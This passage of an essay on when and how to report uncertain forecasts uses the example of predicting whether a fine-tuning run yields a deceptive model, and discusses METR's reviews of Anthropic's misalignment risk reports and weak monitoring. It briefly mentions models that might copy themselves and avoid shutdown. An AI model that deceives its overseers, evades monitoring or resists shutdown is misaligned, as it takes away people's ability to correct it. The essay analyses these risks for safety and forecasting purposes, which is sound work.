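Suppose her team asks only whether the run will make the model deceptive. A wrong answer would cost the team 10 days. If she declines to answer, they will have to find out another way, which costs 3 days. If her chance of being wrong is *e*, answering costs 10*e* days on average, so she should answer only when

10*e* < 3

which means when her chance of error is below 30%. This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 for machines that sort things into categories. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version for yes-or-no questions, in which a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs *c*. Here *c* is 3/10, or 0.3:

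| Probability of "yes" | Best response | With *c* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 − *c* | Yes | Above 70% |
| From *c* to 1 − *c* | Decline to answer | 30% to 70% |
| Below *c* | No | Below 30% |

Her 70% is exactly on the line, so she can expect to do equally well by saying yes or declining.

The forecaster doesn't need an exact probability to use the rule. If declining is a fifth as bad as a mistake (*c* = 0.2), she only needs to know that her answer is more than 80% likely to be right. This suits an intuitive forecaster, who may know that she is fairly sure without knowing how sure. If declining is at least half as bad as a mistake, she should always answer, because the more likely of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

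The version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the costs vary from case to case. The two kinds of mistake can also lose her different amounts of time. If wrongly calling a run safe would lose her 50 days, she should say no only when the probability of deception is below 6%, since 50 × 0.06 = 3. She should still say yes only above 70%. She would therefore withhold a forecast for an average run in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, where the probability is 22%.

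This wastes a lot of what she knows. She would say nothing about either a run at 10% or a run at 65%, though her team would probably want to treat them very differently.

### Why accuracy never requires silence

A forecaster who can give a probability can also report her ignorance. If all she knows about a run is the base rate of 22%, she can say 22%.

Suppose the team will assume some probability *b* if she says nothing, and she believes *q*. By the same algebra that makes honesty the best policy under the Brier score, she expects speaking to improve the team's score by

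(*b* − *q*)²

The improvement in accuracy that a forecaster expects from sharing her forecast can't be negative. If the team would assume 22% and she believes 70%, she expects an improvement of 0.23. If she agrees with the team, the improvement is zero and silence does no harm, but accuracy alone never gives her a reason to prefer silence.

She could be wrong about her own skill. If the runs she rates at 70% actually go bad 30% of the time, a team that adopts her number will have an average squared error of 0.37 on those runs, much worse than the 0.22 it would get by assuming the base rate of 22%. But if she suspects that she exaggerates, she can move her number towards the base rate instead of withholding it. If she doesn't suspect it, she won't see it as a reason to withhold the forecast.

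Some people feel that a guess about an unfamiliar matter isn't really a probability. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *I don't know* (2006), one reader asks whether a one-in-six chance of ancient life on Mars is the same sort of thing as a one-in-six chance of rolling a six. Another suggests imagining that a gunman will shoot you either if a die comes up six or if Mars turns out to have once had life, and that you choose which. If you clearly prefer one, you don't believe that both chances are one in six.

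"I don't know" can still be sensible when it means "I know nothing that would help you". A third commenter gives the example of someone who is 95% sure that a box weighs between 10 and 50 pounds. If someone asked him the weight, he would say he doesn't know, because the range is too wide for most purposes. If the other person then explained that the courier's limit is 70 pounds, he could give a useful answer. A forecaster who thinks she has nothing to offer should therefore find out what the listener is trying to decide.

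### Do numbers mislead the people who hear them?

The case for withholding a numerical forecast has to rest on the effects of publishing it. People usually worry that the number will look more scientific than it is. A 2007 American intelligence estimate on Iraq avoided numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend".

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether numbers have this effect in survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people online. Their paper, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, describes three ways in which false rigour could do harm. Numbers could make decision makers more supportive of whatever someone proposes, make them react too strongly in either direction, or make them less willing to wait for more information. Contrary to the first and third concerns, participants who saw numbers were less willing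 to support risky actions and more willing to gather information.

The choices in a survey have no real consequences, and the professionals were used to reading risk assessments. Someone who sees "10%" on social media may react differently. The experiments also don't test a concern about long reports that Yudkowsky (2021) raises in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He was criticising a capability forecast by the foundation Open Philanthropy, which estimated when human-level AI would arrive and gave a median around 2050. He thought that a huge, careful report full of alternative calculations and admitted uncertainties would probably make readers trust the estimate more, when they should throw it out.

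There is better evidence that early numbers influence later ones. In an experiment reported in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. If an obviously irrelevant number can shift people's estimates, an expert's 70% presumably can too. Yudkowsky mentions meeting someone who seemed puzzled and even offended that he hadn't moved his own estimate towards Open Philanthropy's.

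The risk of anchoring gives the researcher a good reason to withhold her forecast, but only for an hour or so. If her colleagues write down their own probabilities before hearing hers, nobody can anchor on anyone else's number or copy it, which would make a second opinion worth little. Once everyone has done so, anchoring is no longer a reason to keep her number secret.

A number can also distract from a more useful question. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They hadn't thought seriously about whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't have helped much. Harford wonders whether people who swap probabilities of doom are starting a serious conversation about AI or avoiding one. That seems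 a fair criticism of the habit, though a forecaster can answer it by saying which decision her forecast is meant to inform.

### Yudkowsky's refusals

In 2021 Yudkowsky twice declined to publish a probability, once when answering Ngo about the chance that unexpected good fortune would save humanity. About ten minutes after that refusal, he told Ngo that people who don't give possible futures some quantitative weight will have money pumped out of them, because others can exploit their inconsistent choices. He distinguished these planning weights from "spoken numbers". So he thought that a sensible person needs something that works like a probability, but doesn't have to say it aloud.

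In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he also refused to forecast when human-level AI will arrive. He called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", and feared that his stated probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions" if he tried to rely on them. He also worried that such dates are bad for people's mental health. But he acknowledged that his conduct seemed to reveal a distribution with a median well before 2050. That is already a forecast, and it clearly disagrees with Open Philanthropy's, so he withheld only a more precise version.

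His fear of making his judgement worse has some support. In experiments by Friedman and colleagues, using numbers made people more overconfident when they estimated probabilities themselves, and the effect was strongest among the worst forecasters. Similarly, describing a face in words can make people worse at recognising it. But such overconfidence may be fairly easy to reduce. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements.

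Expressing a forecast in words instead of numbers can also lose information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to broad categories like those intelligence analysts use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Those questions soon had answers, though, and nobody knows whether the same holds for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

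A forecaster who states a number can still make her own decisions by intuition. Her listeners don't have access to that intuition, so even a slightly flawed number may be much better for them than none.

Yudkowsky's 2006 post is stricter than his later practice. In an edited chat with a friend, he says that "I don't know" is "always something to say, not to think". People who say it about cryonics, freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later, still have to sign up or not, and mostly don't. He thinks the phrase usually hides an unexamined guess. The friend answers that a boss who loses money on your guess will be angry. Yudkowsky agrees that saying "I don't know" is a good way to stay out of trouble, but says it is then for the speaker's benefit. The boss still has to act, and will plan without whatever the speaker knew.

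By that standard, he could keep his date from the public if he thought it would hurt people. Not working one out for himself is harder to justify, and in 2021 he admitted that he had "literally" not tried to come up with a median year. His best defence is that plans shouldn't depend on the date. He thought most people should choose a policy that works with no more than two years' warning, or with none. If such a policy exists and isn't too demanding, they can follow it without settling whether the median is 2030 or 2045.

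### Véliz's case against trusting the forecasts

Yudkowsky worried about how readers would feel. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford and author of *Prophecy* (2026), thinks that forecasts of catastrophe can also affect who holds power. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at over 10% "within the next decade", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Dozens of journalists asked Véliz to comment.

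In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) tells readers to begin by asking who is making the prediction, whether they stand to gain if people believe it, and what data, if any, the number comes from. These are good questions to ask of any forecaster who can't give reasons. She thinks that predictions are at best educated guesses and more often delusions or "power plays in disguise", and that an executive who calls his product the most important in history is trying to sell it.

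A forecaster's motive is a reason to discount a forecast, but it is a stronger reason for some forecasters than for others. Hubinger also wrote in the post that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. That would be an odd way to promote a product, although a warning can also make a product sound impressive.

She told The Irish Times that attention to these forecasts and panic about them increase the risk, because frightened people may freeze or hand power to those who promise to protect them. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, she argues more generally that predictions about society, unlike weather forecasts, tend to bring about what they predict because they change what people expect.

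Some predictions help bring about what they predict. If enough people believe that a bank will fail, they will take their money out and it will. But a warning can also lead people to prevent what it warns of, and one of Véliz's own examples is a prediction that backfired. Before their 1971 fight, Muhammad Ali predicted that Joe Frazier would be no contest for him. Véliz says this made Frazier fight harder, and Frazier won. People who predict an AI takeover usually hope that their warning will lead others to prevent it. The direction of the effect probably depends on whether listeners think they can do anything, so a forecaster worried about despair might do better to say what would lower the probability than to withhold the forecast.

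Véliz also points out how far apart the forecasts are. Nine expert forecasters in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200, while superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. She concludes that "we are clueless". Some of the gap arises because the two figures are for different events and periods. Yet Véliz also writes that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. If she is right, anyone who had read only the 30.5% figure would be worse informed.

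*Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026) argues that predictions are never facts, because there are no facts about what hasn't happened yet. Martin Cohen, who reviewed the book in The Philosopher, objects that two plus two will still be four tomorrow. A forecaster doesn't need to settle this, because a forecast of 70% describes her present confidence, and people can compare it with what happens whether or not the future was already fixed when she made it.

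The affair is some evidence that public forecasts get misreported. Véliz and The Irish Times both report the prediction as a chance of more than 10% by 2030, but Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. The earlier date may have come from Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned. NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* quotes him as saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", without giving a probability. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be only about 4% over four, so the mistake more than doubled the risk claimed for the years to 2030.

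Véliz gives listeners good reasons to be sceptical and forecasters reasons to be careful about where and how they speak. Her evidence that the forecasts themselves do damage is thin, consisting mostly of historical stories and an acquaintance who felt physically ill. Even if she is right about panic, that would be a reason not to broadcast a number to millions of people, but the fine-tuning researcher could still tell her team what she expects.

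Some information is dangerous no matter who has it, but this is usually the detail behind a forecast rather than the probability. If a researcher knows which 50 examples make a model deceptive, publishing those examples would help someone who wants a deceptive model, but publishing only the forecast of 70% would not.

### Clifford, James and Friedman on making up one's mind

Philosophers have mostly asked when people should believe something, rather than when they should say it. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them and sends it to sea full of emigrants. The ship sinks, but Clifford holds that the owner would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely, because his evidence gave him no right to believe it was safe. Clifford concludes that it is always wrong to believe anything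 on insufficient evidence.

Clifford's principle that it is wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence applies to reassuring forecasts as well as alarming ones. People sometimes use it against alarming forecasts, but Clifford faulted the shipowner in his example for unjustified confidence that nothing would go wrong. The principle also allows a forecaster to say 15% if her evidence supports about 15%.

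William James argued in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that believing truths and avoiding errors are different goals. Someone who cares only about avoiding errors will never believe anything, like a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle for ever rather than risk a wound. James thought people may let their feelings settle a question when the evidence can't, provided the choice is important, both options are real possibilities for them, and they can't avoid choosing.

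Chow's rule is about answers rather than beliefs, but it shows where Clifford and James disagreed. Clifford treats suspending judgement as nearly harmless, so he would answer only when almost certain. James says that it does harm, and the greater the harm, the more risk of error one should accept.

A company that has to release a model or hold it back can act on the probability that the model is dangerous, without believing either that it is dangerous or that it is safe. James's argument might seem to let the company believe whichever it prefers, because it can't avoid choosing. But the shipowner did much the same, and it would be a terrible policy when other people bear the risk.

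The philosopher Jane Friedman argues in *Rational Agnosticism and Degrees of Belief* (2013) that someone can suspend judgement about a claim while giving it almost any probability. Someone who thinks each of ten unrelated claims is 50% likely might reasonably suspend judgement about every one of them, and also about whether all ten are true, although the chance of that is only about 0.1%. If Friedman is right, the researcher can say without contradiction that she hasn't made up her mind about the run and that she puts the chance of deception at 70%, so her doubts are no reason to withhold the number.

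### What silence costs

People act on forecasts even when nobody states them, as Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, points out in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says that congressional hearings on AI assume the risks are large enough to matter, but speakers rarely say how large they think the risks are. Economists, by contrast, have surveyed forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s, so anyone can see how expectations have changed. Karger also says that nobody knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the extinction forecasts he has collected may be too high or too low.

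Stating intuitive forecasts as numbers can still show people what they disagree about. Karger describes a project that brought together two groups, 22 people in all. One group put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the other at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject and hardly changed their estimates. But when the organisers asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including AI killing half of humanity, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Much of their disagreement was about timing. They might never have found that out if they had used only words such as "serious" and "overblown".

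A forecaster who says nothing also leaves no errors for others to learn from. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec made two forecasts about capability. He predicted that supercomputers would perform 10 trillion operations a second by about 2010, and that AI as capable as people would arrive at around the same time. The first forecast came true in 2008, and the second failed. Because Moravec had published both, Yudkowsky could use them in his 2021 argument for keeping quiet about dates, as evidence that knowing the trend in computing power doesn't tell anyone when human-level AI will come.

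Withholding forecasts can also distort the debate, because confident people are the least likely to withhold theirs. Suppose 100 researchers have a view on some risk. Ten say 90%, ten say 1%, and the other 80 are unsure but would say about 15% if pressed. The average of all 100 is about 21%. If the unsure researchers keep quiet, the average of the remaining 20 is about 46%, and the public hears only two extreme views that most researchers don't share.

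Selective silence also makes a record look better than it is. Harford mentions Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods didn't work especially well but who heavily advertised his successful forecasts. A forecaster who speaks only when she feels sure isn't cheating in this way, but listeners still need to know how often she stayed silent.

The researcher can avoid some of these drawbacks while keeping her forecast private. She can write it down with the date, give it to a colleague in a sealed envelope, and have the colleague open it after the run. This keeps the forecast from anchoring her team and leaves a record to score, but the forecast can't inform any decision the team has to make before the envelope is opened.

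### Silence and reassurance at L'Aquila

By March 2009, months of small tremors had alarmed people around L'Aquila. On 29 March, Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician who measured radon gas coming out of the ground, told the authorities to expect a strong earthquake within a week, probably centred on Sulmona, about 40 km from L'Aquila. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that geologists thought his method unsound. The head of Italy's civil protection department announced that the state would prosecute him for causing alarm.

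On 31 March a commission of experts met and concluded that nobody could make a short-term prediction. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, told reporters that according to scientists there was no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy. On 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people.

In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and De Bernardinis to six years in prison. Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* explains that the court convicted them of underestimating the risk and giving the false impression that there was nothing to fear. People often say, incorrectly, that they were punished for failing to predict the earthquake. Prosecutors said De Bernardinis's reassurance had persuaded residents to sleep indoors the night it struck. An appeal court cleared the scientists and cut his sentence to two years, and Italy's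 highest court upheld both decisions, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

"Nobody can predict an earthquake" was true, but it didn't imply "there is no danger". If the officials had said nothing, residents would have relied on their own sense of the danger, and some would have slept outside. Reassuring residents was worse than saying nothing because it gave them a reason to stop taking precautions.

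A probability would have been better than either. Seismologists can't say when a large earthquake will strike, but they know that its probability can rise by a factor of 100 or more. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chance of a large earthquake in a given week rose from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The best yes-or-no answer would still have been no, and it would have been right 99.9% of the time. But a family in an old stone house, knowing this, might well have decided to spend a few nights in the car. In *Lessons of L’Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2013), the seismologist Thomas Jordan argues that the authorities let Giuliani's warnings draw them into answering that sort of yes-or-no question. He told Live Science, in *L'Aquila Earthquake Forces Geologists to Rethink Risk*, that scientists should give the public numerical odds instead of phrases such as "low chance".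 He also thinks that people worry too much about causing panic.

An AI company can make De Bernardinis's mistake by saying that it has no evidence of deception when it hasn't run a test that could find any. The researcher could make the same mistake by saying nothing, because colleagues who are used to her warnings will treat her silence as good news. If she has to withhold a forecast, she should tell them that she is withholding it.

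### A release decision that can wait for a test

Suppose a company is about to release a model. It will gain 10 if the model behaves well and lose 100 if it doesn't, in millions of dollars, say. If the probability of bad behaviour is *p*, releasing the model is worth

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*

on average. This is positive only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. At 5%, release is worth 4.5, and at 20% it loses 12.

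A forecaster who privately believes 20% might keep quiet because she thinks her number is too rough to publish. But the company will still either release the model or hold it back. If it releases models unless someone objects, her silence leaves it 12 worse off on average, assuming she is right. If it holds models back unless someone approves them, a colleague who believes 5% and says nothing leaves it 4.5 worse off on average, under the same assumption. Neither of them needs a precise probability to help, because the company only has to know whether the probability is above or below 9%.

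Now suppose that the company can buy a perfect test for 2. It will then release the model only if the model is safe, so testing is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 2, or 8 − 10*p*:

| Choice | If the risk is 5% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | +4.5 | −12 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect test, then release if it passes | +7.5 | +6 |
| Test that misses half of bad models, then release if it passes | +5 | −4 |

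The perfect test is the best choice at any risk between 2% and 80%, so a forecaster who estimates 5% and one who estimates 20% can both recommend it. Neither needs to publish an estimate before the result comes in. Here the researcher could reasonably say only that the risk is high enough to justify the test.

Real tests miss some bad models. If this one misses half of them but never fails a good one, buying it is still the best choice at a forecast of 5%. At 20%, however, the company should hold the model back, so the decision again depends on the forecast. At 20%, the test is worth buying only if it catches more than 70% of bad models. Someone who wants to put off giving a forecast should therefore check how good the test is.

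Waiting may not help much with the largest risks. The two groups in Karger's project looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might settle their argument about extinction. The most informative one was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and said that such a finding would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 1%. The groups expected even the best question to narrow the 25-point gap between them by only about one percentage point on average. Anyone who has to decide something about extinction risk before 2030 will probably have to do so while the forecasters still disagree.

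## What to report when a single probability says too much

A forecaster who finds a single probability too precise can instead give a lower and an upper bound. Lohn explains this approach with a six-sided die in a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. You have seen three of the die's sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, or 17%. The three unseen sides might all have stars too, so the chance could be as high as 4/6, or 67%.

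If you have to give one number, you could assume that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones, which gives 1/3, or that each unseen side is equally likely to be starred or blank, which gives 5/12, or 42%. The evidence doesn't support either assumption over the other, but the limits of 17% and 67% hold whatever is on the unseen sides.

Lohn calls the lower limit on a claim's probability Belief, meaning the strength of the evidence for the claim. The upper limit is Plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against the claim. The gap between them measures ignorance. He thinks uncertainty about AI catastrophes comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, so a single probability leaves out most of what a decision maker needs to know.

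### Lohn's method, step by step

An expert first divides a total of 1 between certainty that the event will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Then

Belief = *C*

Plausibility = *C* + *I*

Probability = *C*/(*C* + *N*)

The researcher who gave her fine-tuning run a 70% chance of producing a deceptive model might have meant *C* = 0.7 and *N* = 0.3, with no ignorance. She might also have meant *C* = 0.35 and *N* = 0.15, with 0.5 for ignorance, which gives the same probability but a Belief of 35% and a Plausibility of 85%. To find out which, Lohn would still ask for the probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it.

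The answers to the extra questions could show what people disagree about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project on extinction, the worried group gave a probability of 25% and the sceptics 0.1%. Lohn points out that both could have had a Belief of 0.05%. The sceptics would then have had a lot of evidence against extinction (*N* = 0.4995), and the worried group almost none (*N* = 0.0015). In that case, the groups should spend their time on the reasons for expecting humanity to survive. But nobody asked them the extra questions, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ.

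If an analyst only partly trusts an expert, Lohn's next step is to multiply *C* and *N* by the expert's reliability and count the rest as ignorance. An expert with *C* = 0.2 and *N* = 0.8 who is 30% reliable ends up with *C* = 0.06, *N* = 0.24 and 0.7 for ignorance. Her Plausibility rises from 20% to 76%, but her probability is still 0.06/0.30, or 20%, so an analyst who needs a probability would treat her as if she were fully reliable.

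The last step combines experts. Suppose one is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the remaining 85% and 80% are evidence against a catastrophe, the analyst multiplies their weights to get 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief in a catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Lohn uses logarithmic pooling, which is closer to averaging, for experts who have read the same evidence.

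| What the analyst assumes about the remaining 85% and 80% | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, with experts 30% reliable | Dempster's rule | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, with experts 30% reliable | Yager's rule | 7.6% | 59% |
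| The same, but both experts read the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

Two experts who say 15% and 20% can thus produce a Belief of anything from 3% to 32%. The 4.2% is particularly odd because it is far below both forecasts. Dempster's rule gives the answer here that a listener would reach if he started at 50% and treated the forecasts as independent evidence, since each would lower his estimate. If he started at 10%, each would raise it, and he would end up at 28%.

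Dempster's rule can give badly wrong results when experts disagree. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that the patient has concussion. Each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. Because a tumour is the only diagnosis they both allow, the rule assigns it 100%.

Lohn acknowledges that the techniques can give strange and varied results, and that nobody knows whether people estimate Belief and Plausibility more accurately than probability. He mainly wants the techniques to help people communicate risk better. The two extra questions seem well worth asking for this, but the arithmetic for combining the answers adds little that a listener can rely on.

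He also suggests that high Plausibility might motivate stronger policies. High Plausibility alone shouldn't, because anyone who knows almost nothing about a question will find both answers highly plausible. An expert with *C* = 0.001 and *N* = 0.003 gives catastrophe a Plausibility of 99.7% and its absence 99.9%.

### When an interval is enough

A simpler option is to give a range of probabilities, such as 30% to 90%. This suits a forecaster who can rule out some numbers but has no good reason to choose among the rest.

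Whether a range helps depends on the decision. Suppose someone offers you a bet that pays $10 if the half-seen die shows a star. At a price of $1.50, you should take it, because you break even at 15% and the chance is at least 17%. At $7, you should refuse, because the chance can't be as high as 70%. At $4, the break-even point is 40%, which falls inside the range of 17% to 67%, so you can't decide from the range alone. If you use 1/3 as your estimate, you will refuse the bet, and if you use 5/12, you will take it, so your decision depends on what you assume about the hidden sides.

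A wide range of probabilities is often hard to act on. If a listener goes by the worst case in the range, his decision depends on the most frightening number that no one can rule out. If he goes by the middle, he is using a single probability that the forecaster declined to give.

Adam Elga raised a further difficulty with ranges in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). He described two bets on the same event. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. But someone who puts the event's probability at 10% to 80% could lose on average from either bet, so it seems she may reasonably refuse the first and then the second. Defenders of ranges can answer that if she knows both bets are coming, she should plan for them together. But teams often make their decisions one at a time.

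A forecaster doesn't need to narrow her range if all of it lies on one side of the break-even point. The researcher's team should run two days of extra tests if deception is more than 10% likely. With a range of 30% to 90%, she can tell them to run the tests without settling whether 70% is too high. The company deciding whether to release a model had a break-even point of about 9%, so a range of 10% to 50% would settle its decision, but a range of 2% to 20% would not. Before giving a range, a forecaster should therefore ask what her listener has to decide and where his break-even point is. Sometimes he only needs to know that the probability is above 10%, and she may be much more confident of that than of any particular number.

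Ranges are harder to score than single probabilities, because a forecaster who always says 0% to 100% can never be wrong. Over many runs, a colleague can check both how wide the forecaster's ranges were and whether events she put at 50% to 80% happened between 50% and 80% of the time.

She might also give a comparison. If she can't defend 70%, she may still be able to say that this run is riskier than the other four the team has planned. People and AI models can be good at ranking cases but poor at assigning them probabilities, as GPT-5.6 Sol was on Chen and colleagues' benchmark. A ranking is enough to choose which run to test if the team has time to test only one thoroughly, but not to decide whether to test any.

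### Likelihood and confidence on separate scales

Large institutions have tried to separate how likely an event is from how good the evidence is. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), gives analysts at American intelligence agencies seven phrases for likelihood, each with a range of percentages. Analysts may also state their confidence, which depends on factors such as the quality and quantity of their sources and how well they understand the topic. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

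The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also has two scales, one for confidence and one for likelihood. It rates confidence by how much evidence there is and how well that evidence agrees, and generally gives a likelihood only when confidence is high. When evidence is weaker, its 2010 guidance calls for the most informative statement the evidence can support, which may be a range, an order of magnitude or just the direction of a change. When a process is very poorly understood, the IPCC describes what drives it and what to watch.

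The two institutions use some of the same words for different probabilities:

| Phrase | American intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Roughly even, or about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. Readers who don't check what Anthropic means by this could reasonably take it as 2% or 15%. Even a defined phrase may be too broad for the decision. The break-even points for releasing the model and for running the extra tests, 9% and 10%, both fall inside the American range for "very unlikely". The American scale also starts at 1%, so it has no phrase for the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI.

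Readers also misunderstand probability phrases that have official definitions. In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. People generally took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when the sentences included the numerical ranges.

In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the American phrases and 924 participants. Without a guide, people's interpretations matched the official meanings 32% of the time. Printing the range in brackets after the phrase raised this to 66%, but a table that people could open in another window and a box that appeared under the mouse made little difference. A forecaster who wants to use words should therefore print the numbers beside them every time. Even with the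 numbers printed, a third of the interpretations were wrong, which is a good reason to use only numbers.

Confidence levels have caused even more trouble. A paper from the National Intelligence University (completed in 2019, released in 2024) reports that analysts, agencies and senior readers disagreed about what the levels meant, despite repeated attempts to clarify them. Most reports seemed to default to "moderate". The paper also shows that the probability and confidence scales aren't independent. An analyst can sensibly have moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia, but not low confidence that it will almost certainly invade, because near-certainty requires good evidence.

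It is useful for a forecaster to report her confidence separately, even though her probability should already take account of how good her evidence is. Two people can both say 50%, one about a fair coin and the other about a question she has barely studied, but only the second is likely to change her estimate after an hour's reading. A listener needs to know which kind of estimate he has been given to decide whether that reading is worth doing.

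In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser proposed splitting confidence into how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree, and how much new information might change the estimate. In their experiments, national security professionals responded differently to each. To give her team much more information than "low confidence" does, the researcher could say that she is relying on a hunch, that a careful colleague might say 30%, and that a test on Thursday could change her estimate a lot.

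### Low risk and inadequate evidence at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show the value of separating a best guess from a judgement of the evidence for it. Anthropic's report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. METR's best guess, given in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that this rating was correct as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But the reviewers also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

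Someone deciding whether Anthropic should stop using its July models can rely on METR's best guess that the risk was low. METR's judgement that the report was inadequate means the same kind of report would not be good enough for a more capable model. Readers might have trusted the methods if METR had given only the first judgement, or thought the July models dangerous if it had given only the second. METR's reason for thinking the risk low, the models' limited ability, is also useful because it shows readers that the reassurance would not extend to a more capable model.

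Weak evidence also limits how low a risk can be. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about physics experiments in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company's safety argument puts the risk at 0.1%, that there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is 5% if it is. The total is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

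Almost all of this comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. So a reviewer can consistently say "low risk, inadequate evidence", but not "negligible risk, inadequate evidence", which has much the same problem as calling the invasion of Freedonia near-certain.

Readers had to take some of METR's assessment on trust because it drew on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version made Jurkovic and colleagues think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. They had no other inside information and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

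Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, asks evaluators to publish as much of the evidence as possible along with their high-level judgement, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell which evaluators do good work. When the evidence can be shared, publishing it is better than reporting a confidence level. The researcher can at least share the training examples that prompted her intuition.

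A rating also doesn't show how much confidence is behind it. Anthropic's report has a separate section on AI that automates research, which is mostly a question of capability rather than behaviour. METR judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* from ai.rud.is (2026), the August edition rated this risk as low "but with noticeably less conviction", because the models had reached the top of Anthropic's best tests.

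In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low. It added, to paraphrase slightly, that the July models had "plausibly" crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This claim is weaker than a forecast and may be all the evidence supported, but "plausibly" is as vague as "a serious possibility".

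A two-part judgement can be simple enough for others to repeat in full. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi fit both parts of the October review into a ten-word heading.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

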